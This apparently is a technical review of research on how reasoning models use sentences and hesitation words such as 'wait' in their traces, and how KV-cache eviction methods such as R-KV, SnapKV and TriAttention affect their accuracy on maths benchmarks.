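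Resampling can also show how one sentence affects another. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It had missed one 4 in the units place, so the correct difference is 90. Writing that result made the next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", 24 percentage points more likely. That sentence in turn made a step-by-step recheck 32 points more likely, so the doubt did change the reasoning, but the trace still ended with a wrong answer.

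### Which sentences do later ones read?

To find out which sentences receive attention, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights over every pair of sentences. They then computed how much attention each sentence receives from those at least four sentences later. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while receiver heads concentrate it on a few sentences. They identified receiver heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest:

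$$K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives, and $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ sentences. Suppose there are ten sentences. If one receives 55% of the attention and the others 5% each, the kurtosis is about 8. If five receive 15% each and five receive 5% each, the kurtosis is 1.

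Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too, with a correlation of .67. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences. Their scores had an average correlation of .60, although the average was already .45 for randomly chosen heads.

These heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and little to calculations. But self-checks had low importance under resampling, so a sentence can receive heavy attention without having much influence on the answer. Across all sentences, receiver-head attention had an average correlation of only .22 with a sentence's resampled effect on later sentences, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, though.

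A sentence's position also affects its score. Late sentences compete with more earlier text for attention, which lowers their scores, but the later sentences that attend to them are all fairly close by, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position explains their results, but their only correction for it was to ignore the nearest sentences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model, where many of the most heavily read sentences were plans or self-reflection.

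Switching off receiver heads tests more directly whether the model needs what they read. On 32 problems, the full model was right 64% of the time. With 256 of its 1,920 heads switched off, accuracy was 49% if they were receiver heads and 53% if they were other heads from the same layers, a difference that could easily be chance. With 512 switched off, accuracy was 28% for receiver heads and 37% for the others, which is less likely to be chance (p = .02). Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference only became clear when about a quarter of all heads were off. Switching off a head also blocks everything it reads, so this result doesn't show whether the plans in particular matter.

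Finally, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. This is the closest of the four measures to a test of rereading, because the text stayed the same and the blocked sentence had already had its effect on what the model wrote next. The results correlated at .20 with those from resampling, and at .34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

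Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking, like deleting text, gives the model unnatural input, which may account for some of the change. They also used blocking mainly to trace links within a single solution, so their results don't show whether later steps generally depend more on plans or on calculations.

### How many bits are in 66666?

That solution is for a problem that asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

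The model starts with the tempting answer of 20, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, falls as it goes on. In sentence 12 it hesitates ("But wait") and suggests checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of correct continuations rises sharply. No other sentence in the trace has higher importance under resampling than sentence 13. Forced answering doesn't detect this sentence's role, presumably because the model has no better answer than 20 until it has done the conversion.

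Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, including one that also proposed converting to decimal first. The other three led to a wrong answer, including one that began by writing the first 6 as 0110.

In the original trace, the model carries out its plan:

$$6\times(16^4+16^3+16^2+16+1)=419{,}430$$

The number lies between $2^{18}=262{,}144$ and $2^{19}=524{,}288$, so it has 19 bits. The model then writes that this conflicts with its earlier count of 20, repeats the whole conversion, and writes that leading zeros could explain the difference.

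Other sentences appear important when attention is blocked. Blocking attention to sentence 32, where the model reaches 419,430, strongly affected the sentences where it decides to recheck its work and where it confirms the result. Blocking sentence 12 strongly affected the sentence about leading zeros, more than 50 sentences later. GPT-4o labelled sentence 12 as doubt, but that sentence also introduces the idea of a leading zero, and the later step may well have depended on that idea rather than on the words "But wait".

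### Do hesitation words go with wrong answers?

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely models are to start a paragraph with words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", using 230 problems from AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. For R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek, the average probability of "Wait" was 15% in traces with correct answers and 26% in traces with wrong ones. "Alternatively" was also more likely in traces with wrong answers (9%, compared with 4% in correct ones), while "Therefore" was less likely (under 2%, compared with 4%).

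The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had much the same lists of words on each side. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) separately analyzed 6,023 responses from a related 1.5-billion-parameter model and found twice as many hesitation words in wrong responses as in correct ones.

Hwang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, so they don't show that hesitation causes errors. Hard problems probably produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers, and a model may write "Wait" because it has already made a mistake.

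They also looked at when "wait" appears. They cut correct traces off at many points, measured the probability of the right answer at each, and found that this probability often rises suddenly instead of gradually. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". Rethinks tend to revise or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while recalls mostly double-check an answer the model already has, so the text after a recall is an obvious candidate for removal.

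A model can write "wait" often without using it well. s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, wrote around 1.5 times as many rethinks as R1-32B, but R1-32B's rethinks were about four times as likely as s1.1-32B's to precede a very large rise in the probability of the right answer. s1.1-32B seems to have picked up the habit of rethinking from its smaller training set, but less of the judgement about when to rethink.

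In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write "wait" in response to mistakes. They inserted an arithmetic error into otherwise correct working and had a model continue. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, wrote "wait" within two sentences 47% of the time after an error and 20% of the time after correct steps. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for right answers, the figures were 74% and 25%. In this model, "wait" is therefore evidence of an error, though it also appears fairly often when there is none.

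In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found a "Wait" that had less to do with the reasoning before it, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. They approximated the changes that training had made inside the model using small components called features, then traced which features led to particular words. In one solution, the model had correctly concluded that two numbers sum to 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The main causes were features that simply promote such words. The answer 70 contributed little, and no feature added by the training seemed to check it or express uncertainty. Results for several other solutions looked similar.

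### What happens when a model can't write "wait"?

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing any of 17 words while solving problems, by giving those words such low scores that the model had to pick something else. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "check", "verify" and "now". Their results on AIME, averaged over several runs, were as follows.

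| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

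Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, with an average change of about zero, while traces became 14% to 31% shorter. The reasoning as a whole was still necessary. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 47%.

Blocking words such as "wait" doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still threw out a false solution and tested the remaining one in both equations. Without the block, it had gone through essentially the same algebra five times.

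Part of the reason may be that the model's internal state already determines a change of direction before the model writes "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's internal state just before "wait" that lead to different kinds of continuation, such as starting again, recalling a fact or double-checking. If the model can't write "wait", it may still be in that state and change direction using other words.

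Smaller models did much worse without the words. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned from the outputs of larger models, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On the easier AMC competition, their losses were close to those of Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger losses to training, since Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show whether training or size is responsible.

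Ding and colleagues blocked a similar but shorter list of words in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on a larger model's outputs. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. So even a very small model of this kind can be about as accurate without these words, at least on problems easier than AIME.

Blocking words such as “wait” can change how a model fails even when its accuracy stays steady. Before blocking the words, Ding and colleagues attributed 86% of the model's failures to excessive reflection or running out of room. Afterward, they attributed only 37% to those causes. If the total number of failures stayed about the same, other kinds of failure must have become more common. Blocking the words seems to have prevented some useful corrections as well as some endless loops.

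Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated how much information a model's internal state at each token carries about the correct answer, a quantity called mutual information. In traces of about 500 tokens, this quantity rose sharply at 0.5% to 5% of the tokens. When Qian and colleagues converted the states at those tokens into the words they would produce, the most common included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Blocking such words clearly lowered the accuracy of models trained on R1's traces, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen words had little effect.

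The comparison with random words may be too weak a test. If those words came from a model's whole vocabulary, most would rarely appear in a maths solution anyway. The words at the peaks also include "Let", "The" and "To", which are hard to avoid in English and have little to do with hesitation. Accuracy sometimes recovered as Qian and colleagues blocked more words. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead.

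Mutual information also describes the state that produces a word, before the word is part of the text. A peak at "Wait" could mean that the model is at an important point in the solution, but it doesn't show that later steps benefit from reading the word.

Hwang and colleagues' results fall in between. When they blocked the five words most typical of wrong answers, R1-32B's average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Blocking the five words most typical of right answers lowered it only to 80.2%. Words that often accompany failure can still help, perhaps because some mark successful corrections. Each setting had three runs and one test had only 30 problems, so these differences are suggestive at best.

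QwQ-32B lost 4.6 points in the same experiment, but four of its five blocked words were ordinary ones ("This", "If", "In" and "The"). The fifth was "Alternatively". The loss is therefore very weak evidence about hesitation, even though it seems to directly contradict Wang and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues targeted the causes of hesitation rather than the words themselves. They removed about 5,600 features from their approximation of the 7-billion-parameter model. Some of these features promote hesitation words, and others respond to the formatting of the prompt. "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens, and responses shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AMC, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Suppressing the same features in the original model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

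The drop on AIME is only about two problems, but together with Wang and colleagues' results for small Qwen3 models, it suggests that hesitation is most useful on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where the first approach is more likely to fail. On easy problems, most hesitation is probably unnecessary.

Kou and colleagues give the best evidence that a model can learn to reason without these words. They examined 18 models that went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning and had hardly ever written "wait" before the reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 43 points, and 17 of the 18 still hardly used the word. One 32-billion-parameter model reached 91% while writing it four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other hesitation phrases did not take its place.

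By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up "wait" when trained on reasoning traces. This fits the idea that models use the word largely because they learned it from training data, and it may explain why some depend on it more than others. A model that learned to change direction by writing "Wait" may be less able to do so any other way. Some recent models use the word fairly rarely. Qwen3.8-27B, which scores 96% on MATH-500, writes it 0.9 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.3 for R1-32B.

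### Writing a word and rereading it

A sentence can affect a trace by changing what the model writes next or by being reread in later steps. Resampling replaces the sentence before the model writes the rest, so it captures both effects. Deleting the sentence from a finished trace leaves the text it led to in place, so deletion can detect only the effect of rereading.

The problem about 66666 shows how much this can matter. In the table below, the middle column follows from how the model wrote the trace, and the right-hand column is a prediction.

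| Sentence | If the model writes something else there | If the sentence disappears after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The plan to convert to decimal | The model often ends with a wrong answer | Probably little harm, since the plan is complete |
| "419,424 + 6 = 419,430" | Almost never happens, because the sum is fixed | The model needs another copy of 419,430 or has to add again |

Greedy pruning can favour symbols while resampling favours plans because greedy pruning works on complete traces, where a plan has already had most of its effect but a number may still be in use. The traces it pruned were also short, with few changes of direction to preserve.

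Blocking words while a model writes is closer to resampling than to pruning. When Wang and colleagues forbid "wait", the model loses one way of changing direction. The word also never enters the cache, so this kind of experiment can't show whether the model would have read it in later steps.

There is some evidence that models read an earlier "wait", but not that it helps them. Ding and colleagues inserted "wait" into 100 responses that didn't contain it. The probability of another "wait" over the next 20 tokens rose about 100-fold, though from a very low level. Hu and colleagues likewise found that earlier hesitation words contributed to a new "Wait". An old "wait" in the cache may mainly make the model more likely to hesitate again.

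Plans are a harder case, because receiver heads keep attending to them long after the model has written them. Some of this attention may be unnecessary, as it often is elsewhere, but a plan can also contain information the model still needs. In the problem about page numbers, the model planned to count the 4s in the units place before moving on to the other places. Until it has finished, it may have to return to the plan for the next step. The plan to convert 66666 to decimal has only one step, so the model could probably do without it much sooner.

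## How small can the cache of a trace be?

A plan or a number can help later steps only while its entries are still in the KV cache. Researchers test how small the cache can be by lowering the eviction budget until accuracy falls. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a budget of about 1,500 entries was enough for traces ten times as long. Other models needed more, and the percentages reported in different papers are hard to compare.

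### Evicting entries in batches

Scoring the whole cache after every token would be slow, so most recent methods evict periodically. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The cache has a budget of $K$ entries and a buffer for $B$ more. When new entries fill the buffer, the method scores the $K$ older entries, discards the $B$ with the lowest scores, and keeps the newest $B$. With a budget of 1,024 and a buffer of 64, the cache repeatedly grows to 1,088 entries and drops back to 1,024.

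A 15,000-token trace goes through more than 200 of these rounds. An entry from the beginning has to survive every round to be available at the end, and a single low score is enough to remove it.

### How methods score an entry

Let $\alpha_i^{(\tau)}$ be the attention weight of entry $i$ at step $\tau$. Its average over the last $w$ steps is

$$\bar\alpha_i=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_i^{(\tau)}$$

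Several methods build on this average:

| Method | What decides whether entry $i$ stays |
|---|---|
| H2O | The total $\sum_\tau \alpha_i^{(\tau)}$ over all steps so far |
| SnapKV | $\bar\alpha_i$ |
| R-KV | $\lambda\bar\alpha_i-(1-\lambda)r_i$, where $r_i$ measures how much its key resembles other keys |
| VaSE | A large spread of numbers in its value vector, or else a random draw weighted by $\bar\alpha_i$ |
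| TriAttention | The attention it is likely to receive at future distances |

Suppose that 126 had a weight of 0.3 at ten early steps and none since, while a newer token had 0.1 at each of the last eight steps. H2O gives 126 a score of 3.0 and the newer token 0.8. SnapKV, with a window of eight, gives them 0 and 0.1. H2O therefore keeps 126, which the model may no longer need, while SnapKV evicts it, though the model may need to check it later. SnapKV was designed for long prompts, and other researchers adapted it to traces.

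VaSE, Chang and colleagues' own method, reserves some places for entries whose value vectors have the widest range (the largest number minus the smallest) and fills the rest by random sampling. Sampling gives a token that the model hasn't read lately some chance of surviving. A token with a 90% chance of surviving each round has a 19% chance of surviving 16 rounds, or about 1,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues think sampling helps because it makes the surviving entries more diverse. With a budget of 512, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3% on GSM8K under SnapKV and 70.9% when sampling replaced SnapKV's fixed ranking. It scored 80.5% with half the budget reserved for wide-ranging values and no sampling, and 88.4% with the full cache.

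*TriAttention* (2026) describes a method that ignores current attention. Most models encode position by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. How well a query matches a key then depends partly on the distance between them. Before rotation, the queries of most heads point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so a head's average query can stand in for its future ones. For a key $k$ at distance $\Delta$, the main part of the score is

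$$S(k,\Delta)=\sum_f \lVert \bar q_f\rVert\,\lVert k_f\rVert\cos(\omega_f\Delta+\phi_f)$$

where $f$ runs over the pairs, $\bar q_f$ is the average query, $\omega_f$ is the speed of rotation, and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the average query and the key before rotation. The method averages this score over distances that the key will have from future tokens, and adds a term for heads whose queries vary more.

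Some methods combine several of these signals, as AvoKV-E by Yu and colleagues does.

### How R-KV penalizes repetition

*R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is designed for traces that repeat themselves. It uses a buffer of 128 tokens and always keeps the newest eight. With a budget of 1,024, it therefore chooses 1,016 of the other 1,144 entries to keep.

The importance score is the attention an entry receives from the newest eight tokens. R-KV gives each entry the highest attention weight in its immediate neighbourhood, so words next to a number that receives a lot of attention also tend to survive. The redundancy score starts from the cosine similarity between keys, which is 1 if two keys point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. R-KV averages each key's similarity to the others and applies a softmax, so that the scores sum to one. It leaves the most recent matches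 out of this calculation, which helps the latest copies of a repeated passage survive.

The final score gives importance a weight of only 0.1 and redundancy a weight of 0.9, but redundancy mainly affects the choice between tokens that each receive little attention, such as the words of a sentence that appears many times. With 1,144 entries, the average redundancy score is about 0.0009. Average similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no redundancy score can be more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times another, and the largest possible penalty is about 0.006. A token with 20% of the attention gains 0.02, which outweighs any penalty.

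Cai and colleagues found that R-KV needs to score tokens by both attention and redundancy. Accuracy on MATH-500 was highest when the weight balancing the two was 0.1 and lowest when the method used only one of them. Without attention, R-KV may also evict the first few tokens, which models need as attention sinks.

Cai and colleagues illustrate repetition with a question about a class of 30 students. The model works out that 10% of 30 is 3, then goes over this 13 times in 581 words, repeatedly concluding that three students are leaving early. SnapKV kept many of the copies. Cai and colleagues explain that repeated text receives a lot of attention because later repetitions closely resemble it, so the copies keep one another's scores high even though the model hardly needs more than one. The model solved the question with R-KV, which kept a wider range of text, but failed with SnapKV.

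This is a single example, chosen to show R-KV succeeding. If the model wrote the trace with entries already missing from its cache, eviction may also have caused some of the repetition. Cai and colleagues also report that reasoning models' outputs are 8 to 14 times as long as reference solutions and repeat words and word pairs 5 to 7 times as often. But any longer text on one problem will repeat its words more, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of the reasoning is redundant.

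### Is a tenth of a trace enough?

The main result of the R-KV paper is that R1-Llama-8B keeps nearly full accuracy with 10% of the cache. DeepSeek made this model by training a Llama model on R1's traces. Each score averages 64 runs per problem.

| Budget | MATH-500, R-KV | MATH-500, SnapKV | AIME 2024, R-KV | AIME 2024, SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.1% | 32.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 512 | 76.9% | 64.0% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
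| 1,024 | 81.3% | 74.4% | 45.3% | 15.7% |
| 1,536 | 82.3% | 78.4% | 51.6% | 26.0% |
| 2,048 | 82.7% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 32.8% |
| 2,560 | – | – | 53.9% | 39.4% |
| Full cache | 82.4% | 82.4% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

Cai and colleagues count R-KV as lossless at 1,536 entries on AIME and at 1,024 on MATH-500, where it is one point below the full cache. Traces average 15,536 tokens on AIME and 2,979 on MATH-500, so the budgets come to

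$$\frac{1{,}536}{15{,}536}\approx 10\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1{,}024}{2{,}979}\approx 34\%$$

The AIME percentage is much lower, even though AIME needs the larger budget, because its traces are about five times as long and the budget is only 1.5 times as large. Cai and colleagues consider the number of entries more practical than the percentage. The number of entries this model needs at once seems to grow much more slowly than the trace.

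The 10% also describes only the end of an average trace. Until the trace outgrows the budget, the model loses nothing. If $r$ is the budget divided by the final length, the limited cache holds, over the whole trace, a share of

$$2r-r^2$$

of what a full cache would hold, ignoring the prompt and the buffer. That is 19% for AIME and 57% for MATH-500. Different heads also keep different tokens in Cai and colleagues' illustration, so the model as a whole may still be able to read many more than 1,536 of them.

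Cai and colleagues also report 105% of full-cache accuracy with 16% of the cache on AIME. In their table, the 105% is at 2,048 entries, which is 13% of the average trace. The budget closest to 16% is 2,560 entries, where R-KV reaches 108%. The gains are 2.5 and 4.1 points, each about one extra problem out of 30.

With 64 runs on each of 30 problems, random sampling gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The smaller gain could easily be chance. The larger one is harder to dismiss, but it is the largest among several budgets that were all compared with the same full-cache score. If that score was low by chance, every budget would look better than it is. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the largest gain was 0.3 points. These results give little reason to think that eviction improves a model's reasoning.

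R-KV also loses much more accuracy on other models. Chang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on five sets of maths and science problems, with cache budgets of about a quarter of the average trace. Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 65.0% with the full cache to 54.7% under R-KV, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 72.3% to 60.9%. VaSE did better, at 59.1% and 65.8%. SeerAttention-R, which keeps the complete cache and reads a quarter of it at each step, scored about the same as VaSE. Permanently discarding most of the entries was therefore no worse, on average, than keeping them all and selecting from them with SeerAttention-R, though both methods lost about six points compared with using the full cache.

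A test in *TriAttention* suggests why some problems need a larger cache. Qwen3-8B had to simulate a depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time and then returns through earlier branching points, so it needed states it had recorded much earlier. With a cache of 2,048 entries, accuracy under R-KV fell from about 61% at depth 14 to 31% at depth 16. TriAttention roughly matched the full cache up to depth 16 and fell behind only beyond 18. Each depth had 80 problems, but a drop of 30 points is too large to be noise. A search like this may record each branching point only once, without the copies that a trace leaves when it keeps restating its results.

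### Why did R-KV fail in another benchmark?

Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse ranking. They tested eviction methods on eight sets of questions with budgets of 128 to 512 entries. SnapKV-D, their version of SnapKV for traces, nearly matched the full cache, while R-KV did very badly. The table shows their results for R1-Llama-8B. StreamingLLM keeps only the first four tokens and the most recent ones.

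| Method | GSM8K, budget 128 | GSM8K, budget 512 | MATH-500, budget 128 | MATH-500, budget 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV-D | 72% | 72% | 42% | 41% |
| H2O | 37% | 61% | 20% | 36% |
| StreamingLLM | 6% | 56% | 3% | 29% |
| R-KV | 5% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Full cache | 70% | 70% | 46% | 46% |

Different output limits explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues stopped every run at 2,048 tokens, while Cai and colleagues allowed 16,384 on MATH-500, where this model's traces average almost 3,000. The shorter limit is probably the main reason the full cache scores only 46% in Liu and colleagues' test instead of 82%. It doesn't explain why R-KV scored 2% at a budget of 512, far below a method that just keeps recent text.

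The next table puts R-KV's results from several studies side by side. R1-Qwen-7B is another model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces.

| Study | Model and test | Budget | R-KV | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 512 | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 512 | 2% | 46% |
| *TriAttention* | R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 512 | 71.6% | 87.0% |
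| Liu and colleagues | R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 512 | 17% | 47% |
| Cai and colleagues | R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 512 | 29.5% | 49.8% |
| *TriAttention* | R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 512 | 25.8% | 50.4% |
| *TriAttention* | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 2,048 | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | A quarter of the average trace | 49.6% | 66.4% |

The AIME results for R1-Llama-8B agree fairly well across two studies. *TriAttention* also lists 76.9% for that model on MATH-500, but this isn't clear independent confirmation. One attempt at each of the 500 problems would give a multiple of 0.2%, which 76.9% is not, so the figure may come from the original paper.

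Liu and colleagues' results for R-KV are the outlier, and the most likely cause seems to be their implementation or settings. They added R-KV to their software themselves. They list its window and buffer sizes, but not the weight that balances attention against redundancy. If that weight is wrong, R-KV can lose the first few tokens. They also had models always choose the most probable token, which Cai and colleagues avoided because it made results for long outputs vary a lot.

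SnapKV-D's success is suspicious for a different reason. Its accuracy hardly changes between 128 and 512 entries, while every other method in the table improves with a larger cache, except R-KV on MATH-500. With a budget of 128 entries on MATH-500, SnapKV-D kept 91% of full-cache accuracy, while Cai and colleagues' adaptation of SnapKV kept only 39%. One possible explanation is that SnapKV-D's cache was larger than its stated budget.

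The appendix doesn't settle this. It reports peak memory for the other eviction methods but not for SnapKV-D. It describes a window of 128 recent tokens, equal to the smallest budget, but the main results match those it reports for a window of 64. Liu and colleagues also don't state how many entries each cache actually held, or whether eviction could remove the question. Until someone checks these details, SnapKV-D is poor evidence that 128 entries are enough for reasoning.

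In the appendix, Liu and colleagues counted what share of the names, quantities and other key terms from GSM8K were in the cache at the end. For R1-Qwen-7B with 128 cache entries, it was 72.3% under R-KV, H2O and SnapKV-D alike, but accuracy was 4%, 21% and 67% respectively. Having the right words somewhere in the cache at the end evidently doesn't make the reasoning work, though this count can't show which heads had access to them or whether they were there when the model needed them.

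### Can evicting whole steps help?

In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to improve reasoning by removing steps that might distract the model. Every 200 tokens, they interrupted it with an instruction to stop thinking and summarize, followed by the end-of-thinking token, which normally ends a trace. The model didn't write the summary. They used the interruption only to measure how much attention this token gave to each earlier token.

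The method splits the trace into steps at words such as "Wait", "So" and "Alternatively", and scores each step by its average attention. It evicts from the lowest-scoring step first, then moves to the next lowest if needed. The instruction is then removed, and the model continues where it left off.

With R1-Qwen-7B, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 57.9% to 63.4%. Almost all of the gain came from three small competitions, where the model solved three more problems on AIME 2024, four more on AIME 2025 and three more on the 40-problem AMC 2023. On MATH-500, accuracy went from 87.0% to 87.2%. Choi and colleagues ran each test once. Random eviction in the same framework also raised the AIME 2025 score, from 23.3% to 33.3%. The method may help on hard problems, but ten extra correct answers are weak evidence.

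The cache was also nearly full in this experiment. Its average size across the tests fell by only 3%, from 4,971 entries to 4,808, and on two of the tests it grew. When Choi and colleagues imposed a real limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 42.6% with the full cache to 40.2% with half of it and 36.0% with a quarter. They kept the question in the cache throughout and didn't count it towards the limit. StreamingLLM, which keeps recent text, scored 35.4% with a quarter of the cache, so choosing which steps to evict was hardly better.

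### Longer traces and lost answers

A model can repeat work when its cache is small, and how much longer its traces become depends on the eviction method. Liu and colleagues tested R1-Llama-8B on MATH-500 with four cache budgets. Compared with the full cache, the model wrote on average 2% more under H2O, 4% more under SnapKV-D and 16% more under KNorm, which keeps the entries with the shortest key vectors. The output limit probably cut off most of the KNorm runs, so the increase might have been much larger without that limit.

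In one KNorm trace, the model tries to work out the value of stickers and buttons. It defines its units, writes that they may be wrong, tries to reconstruct the question, and defines them again. It writes several times that a large button is worth three small stickers, but never reaches an answer. Some of this may be an attempt to recover lost information, but each new statement also takes up space in the cache and can later be evicted.

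However, trace length is not a reliable sign of damage. Under StreamingLLM, the same model wrote 4% less than with the full cache and was much less accurate. A model that has lost part of its reasoning can also stop early with a wrong answer.

Losing certain entries seems especially likely to cause loops. When Chang and colleagues evicted the entries with the widest-ranging values, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.3%. The model tended to reflect endlessly, and some of its sentences were ungrammatical. Chang and colleagues suggest that these entries help a model move from one step to the next, but they haven't tested what information the entries contain.

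In *KV-Rescue*, Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured such failures with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes fairly short solutions. They used R-KV and let the cache hold up to 128 recent entries on top of the budget. The model generated eight versions of each step, and a separate scoring model picked the best. A solution counted as a runaway if it was wrong and had at least 256 steps. The table gives their results on MATH-500.

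| Budget | Accuracy | Runaways | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.0% | 2.4% | 27 | 673 |
| 512 | 85.2% | – | 32 | 670 |
| 256 | 79.4% | – | 47 | 701 |
| 128 | 69.2% | 6.0% | 64 | 754 |
| 64 | 52.8% | 13.4% | 114 | 960 |

Accuracy seems to fall before solutions become much longer. At a budget of 256, accuracy is 4.6 points lower, but the average solution is only 4% longer. The number of steps rises much faster than the length, probably because a few solutions break up into hundreds of tiny steps.

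Some of the failed solutions turn into unrelated symbols and fragments of different scripts. Others repeat a word or phrase until they reach the limit of 4,096 tokens. Between the full cache and a budget of 64, wrong answers increased by 31 points and runaways by 11, so runaways account for about a third of the added errors. The true share may be higher, because a loop without paragraph breaks could fill the whole output in eight steps of up to 512 tokens each and not be counted.

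These results are another reason not to judge a cache by the share it keeps. On GSM8K, full-cache solutions averaged 307 tokens. A budget of 64 allowed up to 192 entries in total, including those for the question. That is more than 60% of the average solution's length, yet accuracy fell from 96.4% to 61.0% and the average solution doubled to 619 tokens. Without multiple versions of each step, a budget of 64 hurt the larger model more on MATH-500, lowering the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 82.6% to 36.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 80.6% to 46.8%.

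Cheong and colleagues' repair adds a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a full cache. Both models propose the next step, the scoring model picks one, and both continue from it. A detector also stops the larger model when its text becomes too unpredictable or too repetitive. It measures repetition by how much a standard compression program can shrink the text. At a budget of 64, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.8% to 82.2%, close to the full cache's 84.0%, and runaways fell to 0.2%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from mixing the two models' steps, while the detector mainly saved computation.

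The small model scores 73.6% by itself, so switching to it would have recovered 21 of those 29 points. The two models seem to make different mistakes, which would explain the other 8 or 9 points. In one example, the larger model lost track of which quantity the question asked for. The small model kept track of it but made an error in the derivation, and combining their steps gave the right answer.

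## Does it matter which parts of the cache are kept?

R-KV, VaSE and the other methods in the previous section differ mainly in how they score cache entries. *Random Attention*, by Wang and colleagues, tests how much the scores contribute by replacing them with random numbers. As long as the prompt stayed in the cache, evicting at random was about as accurate as the best score-based method they tested.

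### Evicting at random

Random Attention keeps every entry from the prompt and the newest 64 entries from the trace. At each round of eviction, it gives each remaining entry a random score between 0 and 1 and discards the entries with the lowest scores. In the models that Wang and colleagues used, small groups of attention heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads in each layer. Random Attention draws the scores separately for each key-value head.

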